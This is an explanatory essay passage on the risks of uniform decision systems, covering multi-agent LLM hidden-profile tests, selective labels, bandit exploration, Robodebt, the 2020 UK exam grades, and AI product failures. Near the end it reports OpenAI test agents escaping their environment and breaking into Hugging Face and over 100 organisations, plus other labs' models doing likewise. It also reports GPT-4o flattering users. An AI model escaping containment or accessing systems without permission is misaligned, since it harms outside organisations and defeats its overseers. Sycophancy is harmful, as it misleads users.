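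Anthropic tested something close to this with a puzzle that psychologists call a hidden profile. Groups of four agents, all based on the same model, discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted for one. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts, and together these showed that the other option was better.

Groups based on Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time. Groups based on the other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time, less often than the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence once they had it. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*, found a similar gap across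 15 models, with 30.1 per cent accuracy for groups and 80.7 per cent for single agents with full information.

Human groups often fail in the same way. People mostly discuss what everyone already knows, and someone with an awkward fact may never mention it or may drop it once the others agree. Anthropic doesn't report how people score on its puzzles, so its results can't show whether copies do worse than a committee of officials. The score for Mythos 5 suggests that copies don't inevitably have this weakness.

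An agent that gave more weight to every unusual report would do better on the hidden profile but worse when one of its sources lies. In a separate Anthropic experiment, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of whom sometimes lied. Some models trusted the liar too much, and their choices got worse as the lies became more frequent.

The puzzle was also easier than the agency's situation in one important way, because the agents had to hold a discussion. A copy that decides one claim and then stops has nobody to tell. The missed rent happens after its work is finished, so it may never find out, though a later copy could if someone adds the news to a file it reads.

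### How a simulated market broke up the agreement

Copies that agree at first may stop agreeing if their environment responds to their choices. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 agents each hired one of 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. Although the agents had five different priorities, such as low cost or reliability, the most popular company received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices on the first day, depending on the run, and the top three received 79 per cent on average.

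No company could carry that much freight, so the early favourite filled up, raised its price and turned customers away to their second and third choices. In one run, its share of first choices fell from 74 to about 12 per cent. Across the main runs, the top three companies ended up with 42 per cent of first choices, compared with 18 per cent if agents had chosen at random. Some of the customers who went elsewhere tried companies with no reviews, and those companies' ratings became accurate within the month. This restored a kind of exploration, which means choosing an option that doesn't currently look best in order to learn how good it is.

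To find out whether price or limited capacity mattered more, Ezaki and colleagues made prices respond more slowly. The favourite declined more slowly but ended at about the same share, so the capacity limit had caused most of the decline. The correction raised the average price customers paid from 0.53 at the start to 0.96 by the end.

Letting agents see how much room each company had left worked better. The top three companies' final share was 29 per cent, compared with 46 per cent in a larger set of runs without this information, and the customers' average gain was roughly twice as large. Mixing models from three suppliers had no clearly detectable effect. Showing each agent a shorter random list of companies also kept demand more spread out for two of the three suppliers' models, largely because many lists left out the favourite.

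The benefits agency has no constraint like a full truck that would push some copies to choose differently. If every copy refuses claims that mention groceries, there is no limit on the number of refusals and no rising price to discourage the next one. The agency's spending falls, which may look like success, and the copies can keep refusing these claims until claimants or their advocates object.

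## What a single decision-maker stops learning

A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so it can't identify mistaken refusals from its own records. This is the same selective labels problem that complicated the comparison of bail judges with an algorithm. When banks disagree, another bank may lend to the same applicant and learn whether they repay. If every bank used one model that refused every loan of a certain kind, no bank would find out whether any of those refusals were mistaken.

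A benefits agency can have a similar gap. Suppose its inspectors check a sample of paid claims each month to find people who were not entitled to the money. If the agency's model refuses every claim that mentions groceries from a relative, the sample will never include one, and the inspectors can't find out whether paying those claims would have been an error. Appeals help because a tribunal decides whether the claimant was entitled, but it sees only the people who appeal.

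Missing outcomes can make a model look much better than it is. Suppose a bank's model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 570 of them repay. The bank sees outcomes only for the people it approved, so the model appears to have been right 95 per cent of the time. If 300 of the 400 people it refused would also have repaid, it was right about only 670 of the 1,000, or 67 per cent.

This is a problem for regulators as well as banks. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be too high, for example if the people a court refused bail would not have reoffended. An agency testing a replacement for its current system has the same difficulty because, as D'Amour (2025) points out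 in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the test data come from the system the agency hopes to improve.

### How lenient judges filled in missing outcomes

Disagreement among human judges supplies some of the missing outcomes, because lenient judges release people whom strict judges would detain. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used this disagreement to test an algorithm on New York City bail cases. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would miss court, so the researchers trained the algorithm to predict that.

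The researchers couldn't tell what a defendant jailed by a judge would have done if the algorithm had released them. But they did know what would have happened if the algorithm had jailed someone a judge released, since a person in jail can't miss a court date. They therefore started with the most lenient fifth of judges, who released 82.9 per cent of defendants, and asked what would happen if the algorithm jailed more people.

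For every 1,000 defendants, the most lenient fifth of judges released 829 and the next most lenient fifth released 763. Chance largely decided which judge heard a case, so the two groups of judges saw similar defendants. The algorithm could match the stricter group's release rate by choosing 66 of the 829 to jail, starting with those it rated most likely to miss court. The researchers already knew which of the 829 had missed court, so they could count the missed court dates among the remaining 763.

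The stricter judges jailed 66 more people per 1,000, which reduced missed court dates by 9.9 per cent. Jailing the same number of people chosen by the algorithm would have reduced them by 20.1 per cent. The algorithm could also have matched the judges' result by jailing only 28 more people per 1,000.

The same researchers called this method contraction in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) and also applied it to health care and insurance data. It gives the right answer only if the lenient judges were no better than others at noticing warning signs missing from the files. Kleinberg and colleagues found evidence that the lenient judges were no better at this.

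Contraction still provides no outcomes for the 171 defendants per 1,000 whom even the most lenient group of judges jailed. To estimate how those people would have behaved, the researchers used released defendants whose files looked similar. This is weaker evidence, because a judge may have jailed someone for a good reason that was not in the file.

If every court followed one model with one cutoff, the city could not learn from courts that were more lenient than others. It could still use its records to test a stricter rule, by removing people from the group it had released, but it could not test a more lenient rule this way. Over time, its evidence could show that tightening the rule would help, but would rarely show that relaxing it was safe.

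Human decision-makers also leave this gap when they all agree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using the experts' shared decision to fill in the missing outcome when their agreement seems to come from expertise. That may be reasonable for doctors who reached the same conclusion separately. Agreement among 1,000 copies of a model is much weaker evidence, because the copies would share any mistake.

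### What a model learns from inconsistent recruiters

Human inconsistency can improve a model before that model replaces the humans. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, describes a recruiter who chooses between two candidates for an interview. The recruiter is biased towards the weaker candidate but is also swayed by passing moods, and chooses the stronger one when:

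r × p₁ + η > r × p₀ + b

- r is the recruiter's reward if the chosen candidate passes the interview.
- p₁ and p₀ are the stronger and weaker candidates' chances of passing.
- b is the recruiter's bias towards the weaker candidate.
- η is a random shock, such as a change of mood, which averages zero.

Suppose r is 1, the candidates' chances of passing are 60 and 50 per cent, and b is 0.3. The recruiter then chooses the stronger candidate only if η is above 0.2. If the shocks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, this happens about 16 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.05, it happens about once in 32,000 choices.

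The erratic recruiter therefore creates many records of how the disfavoured candidates perform, and a model trained on those records can learn that these candidates do well. The steady recruiter creates almost none, so a model trained on the steady recruiter's decisions is likely to copy the bias. Cowgill shows that an algorithm trained on human decisions can remove human bias only if those decisions were noisy enough.

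A field experiment at a large company supports this. An algorithm trained on the company's past recruitment of software engineers overrode human screeners in randomly selected cases. Candidates whom only the algorithm wanted to interview were 14 per cent more likely to pass the interview and get a job offer than candidates whom both chose. The effects were strongest for candidates whom recruiters had usually rejected but judged inconsistently.

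A company's first hiring model may therefore get some of its skill from training on the inconsistent decisions of the people it replaces. The next model will learn from the first model's decisions, which may contain much less of the random variation that is useful for learning.

### How retraining can exclude a group permanently

Companies often retrain a model on recent results so that it can correct its mistakes. This fails if a mistake prevents the results that would reveal it from being recorded. In *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) study a lender that repeatedly trains a model on its loan records, uses the model to decide on new applicants, and adds the results of the approved loans to the records. They call it censoring when the model refuses everyone with certain characteristics in every later round, so that the lender never observes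 an outcome for them.

Poor records can start the process. In one example from Chien and colleagues, 70 out of 100 similar applicants would repay, but the training data wrongly label 40 per cent of those 70 as failures, so only 42 appear to have repaid. A model that approves anyone with a better than even chance of repaying then refuses the whole group, when it should approve them all. Fixing the record-keeping doesn't help if the lender keeps the old data, because the lender makes no new loans to this group that could correct the error.

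Temporary caution can have the same effect. Chien and colleagues simulated a lender that adjusted its approval rule once, as a bank might do in a recession. The lender then rejected one group of applicants in every later round, although it retrained its model each time.

In their main simulations, the excluded group made up 15 per cent of applicants in most settings. The researchers removed from the initial training data every member of the group who had repaid, then ran the lender for 12 rounds. In one setting, the model never approved anyone from the group, whereas it approved 58.6 per cent of the group when the training data included those members. Across seven settings, approval rates for the group were between 0 and 2.7 per cent with those members removed, compared with 34 to 66 per cent with them included.

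The lender would have had trouble noticing, because the worse model scored slightly better on the lender's own records. A common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who would repay above one who would not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. In the setting where the lender approved nobody from the group, the model scored 0.795 on the loans that the lender made, and the model with complete data scored 0.779. On a fair sample of all applicants, the first model scored 0.671 and the second scored 0.777.

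Removing every good example is an extreme way to start, and refusing a whole group is not always a mistake, since its members might have defaulted. But the lender can't tell whether they would have. Having many lenders doesn't always solve the problem. Chien and colleagues cite an estimate that about 26 million US consumers struggle to get credit because they have no credit history, which they can't build without credit.

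An agency that uses a general-purpose language model might never retrain it on past decisions. The agency would then avoid this cycle, but the model would not learn from its mistakes. The cycle could return if the agency gave the model past decisions as examples to follow.

### Giving up on the better option

A decision-maker can also stop learning because of bad luck. Suppose the benefits agency can either phone claimants or send them a form to check how often they get help from relatives. Phoning leads to the right decision 70 per cent of the time and the form 60 per cent, but the agency doesn't know this. It tries each method ten times, reviews the decisions and finds that phoning led to the right one five times and the form six.

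If the agency always uses the method with the better record, it will now send forms. The form's success rate will settle near 60 per cent, while the recorded rate for phoning stays at 50 per cent because nobody phones. The agency would return to phoning only if the form's average fell below 50 per cent, which becomes less likely as the agency sends more forms. With 100,000 cases a day, it would make about 10,000 avoidable wrong decisions daily.

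Such bad luck is fairly common. A method that is right 70 per cent of the time has about a 15 per cent chance of succeeding five times or fewer in ten tries. If phoning were right 90 per cent of the time, the chance would be only about one in 600. The agency is therefore most likely to drop the better method when the two have similar success rates. The loss is then small in each case, but it adds up because a national agency decides a great many cases.

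Computer scientists call this kind of choice a multi-armed bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine. A player faces several machines with unknown payouts and sees only the payout of the one they play. Playing the machine with the best record is called exploitation, as opposed to exploration, and a player who only exploits is called greedy.

One alternative, the upper confidence bound method, ranks options by an optimistic estimate of their value. Suppose two job applicants each have an estimated 30 per cent chance of being hired if interviewed. The estimate could be off by 5 percentage points for the first, who has a familiar background, and by 20 for the second, whose background is unusual. Their optimistic estimates are 35 and 50 per cent, so an employer using the method interviews the second applicant and learns more from the result.

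*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compared this method with a greedy model, using applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Greedy model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

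Both models chose applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose, but the greedy model interviewed less than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants, even though the researchers kept updating it with new results. Exploration lowered the estimated hiring rate by 5 percentage points compared with the greedy model, an immediate loss from interviewing less familiar applicants to learn about them. The hiring rates are estimates because the company, like a bank, knew only what happened to the people it selected. Li and colleagues checked the estimates partly by comparing strict and lenient screeners, as in the examiner design.

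### One shared record or several separate ones

Many greedy decision-makers may explore more than a single one does, because bad luck doesn't affect them all in the same way. Hedden and Raghavan tested this idea with a model of people who arrive one at a time and choose between two options. Each option has a fixed but unknown chance of success. Everyone sees the same few initial results and then chooses whichever option has the higher average.

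In the monoculture, everyone adds to one record and can see all earlier results. In the polyculture, people belong to separate groups, and each group sees only its own results after the initial ones. At the end, an observer combines all the data, and the system has failed if the better option does not have the higher average.

Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, the monoculture is more likely to fail. A greedy group eventually settles on one option and stops switching. If a group has a probability p of settling on the worse option, a monoculture fails with probability p. In a polyculture, even one group that settles on the better option keeps producing evidence about it. If other groups have settled on the worse one, the observer sees ever more results for both and can tell which is better. In the long run, the polyculture can therefore fail only if all its groups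 settle on the worse option. With k independent groups, this gives:

- chance of failure with one shared record = p
- chance of failure with k separate records = pᵏ, at most

If p is 0.2, a single record fails one time in five. Five independent groups all abandon the better option with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, about once in 3,000.

Real groups are not independent, and even the groups in this model share their initial results. Suppose those results are encouraging half the time and discouraging half the time. Each group has a 5 per cent chance of settling on the worse option when they are encouraging and a 35 per cent chance when they are discouraging. The average is still 20 per cent, but all five groups now fail about 0.26 per cent of the time, about eight times as often as if they were independent. If every group were misled by the same first report one time in five, five groups would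 do no better than one. Offices that follow the same guidance, or use models trained on much the same text, could come close to this.

The theorem covers only long periods, but simulations with 1,000 choices gave similar results. The monoculture identified the better option less often than the polyculture, and adding more separate groups reduced failures further.

However, the theorem measures what an observer could learn, not how many people get the better option. If each of five groups has a 20 per cent chance of settling on the worse option, then on average a fifth of people will get it. With one shared record, there is a 20 per cent chance that everyone will get it, so the average harm is the same. The five groups do better only if somebody compares their records and tells those that settled on the worse option to switch.

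The philosopher Kevin Zollman, whose work Hedden and Raghavan cite, simulated scientists choosing between two methods. Each scientist saw only their own results and those of the colleagues they were connected to. Communities with fewer connections were more likely to agree eventually on the better method, because an early run of bad results did not reach everyone and some scientists kept testing a method that others had given up. But these communities also took longer to agree. That delay may be acceptable for a scientific question that can wait, but at a benefits agency it leaves more claimants on the worse method in the meantime.

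### Exploration that happens anyway

Hedden and Raghavan give several reasons why a monoculture might explore enough in practice. Google, Netflix and LinkedIn sometimes show users results other than the ones they expect to be best, because they would otherwise miss good ones. An agency could also build trials into a single model.

Individual customers have little reason to take part in such trials. Hedden and Raghavan point out that nobody wants to buy a car that is probably worse just to inform later buyers. A national agency has more reason to run trials, because it will make the later decisions itself. Suppose an agency that decides 100,000 cases a day phones 1,000 claimants one day instead of sending them forms. If phoning is 10 percentage points worse, the trial causes about 100 extra wrong decisions. If phoning is 10 points better, switching to it prevents 10,000 wrong decisions every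 day. An office with 100 cases a day would prevent only 10, so it has much less reason to run a trial alone. A single decision-maker can therefore gain more from exploring than separate offices can, but it has to choose to explore, whereas inconsistent officials explore by accident.

Users can also explore without anyone planning it. Some have unusual tastes, ignore the recommendation or enjoy taking risks, and Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that even a small number of such people can provide enough exploration. This works well for restaurants, where customers choose for themselves, but claimants can't choose how an agency decides their case. Caseworkers could still provide some variety by overruling the model, as many bail judges did.

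Hiring forces some exploration because two firms can't employ the same person at once. Even if all firms rank applicants identically, most must hire people who weren't their first choice, and so learn about them. To test whether this exploration was enough, Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates, with every firm learning how all the hired candidates performed. Firms that started with different information still hired better candidates overall than firms that started with the same information, and their combined records identified the best candidates more accurately.

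Part of this advantage came from how the simulation started. Each firm in the polyculture began with its own five results for every candidate, while all the firms in the monoculture shared one set of five, so with ten firms the polyculture had 50 results per candidate. When Hedden and Raghavan gave the monoculture all the polyculture's initial information, in effect combining several algorithms into one, it hired better candidates than the polyculture and identified the best ones about as well. In hiring, then, separate firms may be valuable mainly because they bring more information, which a single system could also use if somebody collected it.

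Nothing similar makes a benefits agency move down a list. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice for future work because those fields also differ from hiring in important ways.

### Policies that governments choose only once

The bandit model fits decisions that recur often and produce quick results. A website can learn from one click before it serves the next visitor. Grocery claims recur every day, but their results are slow. If errors take 60 days to surface, the agency will make 6 million decisions before it discovers the first day's mistakes. Separate groups of offices would wait just as long.

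The model also assumes that each option's chance of success never changes. In practice, an abandoned method may become the better one, for example if more claimants get mobile phones and become easier to reach. A greedy agency would still rely on its old results. Over many years, failing to explore is therefore more serious than the theorem suggests.

Other choices come only once, such as Indiana's decision to sign a ten-year contract for its welfare system. Exploration is valuable because it improves later choices, so a government that will never face the same choice again has little reason to try an option that looks worse. Another government might still benefit from the result. Indiana could have learned from Texas's failed pilot, but its officials explained the failure away.

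When a choice will be made only once, having several decision-makers mainly spreads the risk. Suppose each of five regions independently has a 20 per cent chance of choosing a harmful policy. The chance that at least one does so is 67 per cent, while the chance that all five do is about 1 in 3,000. If one national body with the same error rate chose for everyone, the whole country would have a 20 per cent chance of getting the harmful policy. The expected number of people harmed is the same in both cases. Separate choices are better if harming everyone at once is more than five times as bad as harming one region, as it might be if food banks in unaffected regions could send help.

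## Who noticed first when uniform systems went wrong

Spreading a risky choice across several regions helps only if somebody recognises a mistake and stops it. When one rule or model goes wrong for many people, someone has to notice the fault and realise that the separate complaints have one cause, and then the people in charge have to act. Governments and AI companies have failed at each of these steps, and natural variation sometimes made the fault harder to find.

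### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a faulty calculation to demand money back from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients. The scheme, later known as Robodebt, compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the scheme spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights. If the result was higher than the income someone had reported, that person had to prove that they had not under-reported or they got a demand for repayment.

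Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The scheme would have averaged her $26,000 over the whole year and assumed that she earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had truthfully reported no income. If an income of $1,000 would have cut her benefit by $400 a fortnight, she would have received a bill for $5,200. Averaging works for people on a steady salary, but many benefit recipients work irregularly, and the scheme made the same error in their cases.

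A pilot of Robodebt began in April 2015, according to the 2023 report of the official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Staff had previously done about 20,000 reviews a year by hand, and the online version launched in September 2016, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a legal blog's extracts from that report. By the end of 2016, the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week. The online system affected at least 200,000 people between November 2016 and March 2017.

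Government lawyers saw the fault first, advising in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal sent to ministers in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while the two departments were preparing the proposal.

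Staff who worked on the cases noticed next. In *Robodebt*, the public policy scholar Don Moynihan reports that compliance officers told managers about problems in early 2016, in person and in writing. Some also told the national media that the department was imposing debts without proof. The department's leaders dismissed the officers' warnings. The first came months before the online launch, when the department could still have spared most of the people it later pursued.

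Judging by its own figures, the department had little reason to listen. Moynihan says it measured the scheme by gross savings and treated a recipient's failure to reply as confirmation that the debt was correct. Some people also accepted a debt by accident, by clicking "Next" on a web page without reading the legal text above the button. The scheme therefore looked more accurate when people were confused or never received the letter.

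By December 2016 the complaints were public, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare groups, asked the government to suspend the robodebt scheme. The department paused the online system in January 2017 to make improvements. In February a staff member emailed the department's head about "a very dramatic change within the last 18 months" in how the department calculated debts, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

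The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was well placed to connect these reports. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the scheme resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. The government stopped basing debts on averaging alone in November 2019, two months after its Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful.

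Tribunals had questioned whether Robodebt was lawful, but each ruling concerned one person's debt. A department can lose such a case, cancel that debt and go on sending the same letter to everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a system for bringing significant rulings to the attention of senior officials. It also recommended publishing those that involved important points of law, so that other claimants and their lawyers could find them.

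Sources differ on how many people were affected. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and quoted a minister who said there were 433,000 victims. Information Age says 526,000 people received debt notices. Moynihan links the scheme to at least two suicides.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is strong evidence against relying on a small-scale start to protect people from a bad policy. The scheme had a pilot, more than a year of slower growth and staff who objected in time, but the department expanded it anyway. With more variation between offices, the department would probably have received more warnings and ignored those too. Supporters of uniformity can also point out that, because one formula had caused the debts, the government could cancel every debt that relied on it and repay the money without asking thousands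 of officials to explain their decisions.

### Scotland's exam results and England's

When the governments of the United Kingdom cancelled school exams in 2020 because of COVID-19, teachers estimated their pupils' grades instead. Teachers tend to be generous, so the exam authorities adjusted the estimates to bring them closer to each school's past results. A strong pupil could therefore lose a grade because earlier pupils at the same school had done badly.

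Scotland published its results on 4 August. The exam authority there had lowered about 125,000 grades, roughly a quarter of the total. This cut the pass rate for Highers, the exams Scottish pupils take to enter university, by about 15 percentage points in the poorest areas and 7 in the richest. Pupils protested within days, and on 11 August the Scottish government restored the teachers' estimates.

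Two days later, England was due to publish its A-level results, which decide most university places there. Ministers responded to the Scottish reversal by promising that pupils could appeal using their mock exam marks, then published the results as planned on 13 August. The English formula had lowered nearly 40 per cent of teachers' estimates, or about 280,000 grades. The government backed down on 17 August and let pupils keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the formula's.

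Scotland served as an unplanned trial, because it runs its own schools and published its results nine days earlier. England's ministers saw a similar scheme collapse there and still went ahead. Two days was very little time to change course, since the authority had already calculated the grades and universities were waiting for them. But the warning did come in time for younger pupils, whose results for GCSEs, the exams taken at about 16, were due on 20 August. They also received the higher of the two grades, without first being sent lowered ones.

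This is the best support in these cases for the idea that uneven timing limits harm, but it also shows why a uniform failure may be easier to stop. A-level pupils all received their results on the same morning, knew what grades they had hoped for and could compare results with their friends, so their anger reached ministers all at once. Robodebt letters reached separate households over several years, and many recipients had little money or influence. A gradual rollout keeps the early harm small, but it may also keep the early protest too small to stop the policy.

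The correction had drawbacks. The share of A-level entries awarded one of the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third, and some universities had more qualified applicants than places.

### A trial that measured the wrong thing

OpenAI tested its overly flattering GPT-4o update on a small scale before releasing it widely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given a new version with those of users who still have the old one. The company looked at measures such as thumbs-up ratings and which answers people preferred. Users seemed to like the update, and its automated test results generally looked good.

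Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before release disagreed, saying that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery as such. OpenAI had to choose, and it trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' vague unease.

The trial was unlikely to reveal this fault, because people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI had added user ratings to the model's training, which probably helped cause the problem, and the same kind of rating then helped the update pass its test. A longer or wider trial would probably have produced more good ratings.

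OpenAI began the full release of the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. By Sunday its monitoring, which included user feedback, had shown that something was wrong. That night the company changed the instructions that every copy received, which removed much of the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours and ended about five days after the release began.

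This speed supports the case for uniformity. Evidence arrived quickly because so many people encountered the fault at once, and OpenAI could correct every copy almost as fast as it had changed them. But uniformity also exposed all those people to possible harm. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company does not say how many were harmed, but it says the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that many people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

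Flattery is also easier to spot than a wrongly refused benefit. A user can see that praise for a poor idea is excessive. But if the agency refuses a claimant over a sister's groceries, the claimant sees only one letter and may assume the law requires the refusal.

### When differences between copies hid the fault

Anthropic had a different problem in August 2025, when some users of its Claude models complained of poor answers and others noticed nothing. The company runs Claude on three kinds of computer chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and intends users to get equally good answers from each. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped:

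- A routing error affected some requests to Claude Sonnet 4, including 16 per cent of them in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- A wrong setting on servers using Google's chips corrupted some answers.
- An error in the software that translates programs for Google's chips affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic said each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, which created "a confusing mix of reports". One fault lasted from 5 August to 4 September, according to the company's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025). In the log, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find the faults.

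These differences could have helped the engineers. Suppose each kind of chip handles a third of requests, and users normally complain about 1 per cent of answers. If a fault triples complaints on one kind of chip, the overall rate rises only to 1.7 per cent, which might look like an ordinary bad week. Splitting the complaints by chip would show rates of 3, 1 and 1 per cent, making it clear which kind had the fault. This works only if the engineers know which chip produced each answer. InfoQ reports that Anthropic promised better tools for investigating users' reports without sacrificing their privacy, which suggests that its engineers had found it hard to trace individual complaints.

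The differences may still have limited the harm. Even if the routing error had affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests for all 30 days, that would be no more requests than a fault in all of them would affect in about five days. The true figure was lower because, according to the log, the error affected only a small percentage of requests and grew more common from 29 August. A fault in every answer would surely have been noticed sooner, but it would have affected fewer people only if it had been noticed within a few days.

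Similar confusion returned in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to give faster answers | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
| An instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April |

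Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Staggered adoption usually helps researchers separate causes if they know which group received which change and when. Anthropic had made the changes itself, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Its own tests did not reproduce the problems.

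Anthropic's staff were not all using the version that customers had. Two unrelated experiments, one of them internal only, also hid the memory bug from the engineers. Here variation made a fault harder to see for the people best placed to fix it, contrary to the hope that variation will expose faults. Anthropic credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples. It has since decided that more of its staff should use the exact public version.

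### One supplier's faults in many organisations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face worked out that an AI agent was responsible but did not know which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI then announced that the models were its own.

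Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that about two months earlier, an internal OpenAI team had noticed agents getting onto the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

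The company then searched its records for other incidents. By the start of October it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to *OpenAI Has Sent Notices of Sketchy AI Behavior to Over 100 Organizations So Far* (McKay, 2026). Some were organisations whose security an agent "may have bypassed" and others had websites that an agent had slowed or disrupted, so the total is not a count of successful break-ins. The review covers 50 petabytes of data, costs more than half a million dollars a day and will take months.

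Each of these organisations could see at most what had happened on its own systems, and might have blamed a criminal or a faulty program, or noticed nothing. Only OpenAI had the records to show that the incidents were related. This partly supports the argument that one system is easier to inspect, because searching across dozens of unconnected suppliers would have been much harder. But the affected organisations also had to depend on a company that had reasons to fear lawsuits and does not plan to disclose every incident publicly.

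The incidents seem to have had a common source, though they involved more than one model and happened on more than one day, so they are not a pure example of identical copies making one mistake. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. Using another supplier might not have avoided the problem, since Anthropic and Meta also said their models had broken into real systems during testing.

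In January 2026, Microsoft's Copilot assistant was summarising emails that customers had labelled confidential, because of an error in the code around the model. Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* reports that customers discovered the fault on 21 January. Microsoft started releasing a fix in stages on 10 February, and some customers were still waiting for it when Neowin published its article. A staged release protects customers if the fix is faulty, but it leaves those who receive it last exposed to the original error for longer.

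### Producing a warning and heeding it

Someone noticed a problem before the full launch in several of these cases, but early warnings did not reliably lead to quick corrections.

| Case | Warning before the full launch | Time from full launch to reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Legal advice in 2014 and staff complaints in early 2016 | About 38 months |
| English A-level grades | Scotland's reversal | 4 days |
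| GPT-4o update | Unease among expert testers | About 4 days |
| Claude routing error, 2025 | None that Anthropic mentions | 30 days |
| Claude Code's reduced reasoning, 2026 | Tests that showed slightly weaker answers | 34 days |

Robodebt had the earliest and most specific warnings but took by far the longest to stop, probably because the people who could stop it gained from letting it run. The government had promised savings, and every wrongly recovered debt counted towards them. OpenAI and Anthropic risked losing customers if they kept a bad version, and could easily go back to the old one. England's ministers faced furious families, and already had the teachers' estimates to use instead.

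Suppose a benefits agency has a 90 per cent chance of receiving a warning about a faulty rule, a 90 per cent chance of connecting the complaints once it has been warned, and a 10 per cent chance of acting once it understands them. It will correct the fault only about 8 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081). Enough variation between offices to guarantee a warning would raise this to only 9 per cent, while leaders who acted 90 per cent of the time would instead raise it to 73 per cent.

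Variation would matter more in a well-run agency that receives few warnings. An agency with a 10 per cent chance of receiving a warning and a 90 per cent chance of success at each of the other points would also correct the fault about 8 per cent of the time. Raising the chance of a warning to 90 per cent would then help as much as better leadership did in the first agency. An agency that replaces its staff with copies of one model may become more like this second agency, because it loses the compliance officers who complain and the testers who sense that something is wrong.

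Variation may also make it easier to abandon a failing system, because there is something to return to. OpenAI still had the previous version of GPT-4o, and a third of Indiana's counties had never switched to the state's automated welfare system. An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers and deleted its old model may keep a bad system because it has no other way to pay benefits.

### Failures that never became famous

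These cases are a biased sample, because a fault that someone fixes early rarely becomes a scandal. In 2025 an AI system gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of the 750,000 essays in Massachusetts' state school tests. The errors were spread over 145 school districts, an average of about ten each, so no district had much reason to suspect a general fault. In mid-July a teacher in Lowell noticed that some pupils' scores did not match their essays, and told the principal. This one warning was enough because the state sends out preliminary results to give schools time to report such problems, and because it was willing to act. The state resolved the problem by early August.

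Suppose officials launch 100 faulty policies, heed warnings about 80 and fix them within weeks, but ignore warnings about the other 20. If 15 of the ignored failures become famous but only one of the fixed ones does, 15 of the 16 famous cases will involve ignored warnings. A reader of those cases would conclude that warnings are nearly useless, although officials heeded them four times out of five. Robodebt therefore shows that a government can ignore a successful pilot's warnings for years, but not how often governments do so.

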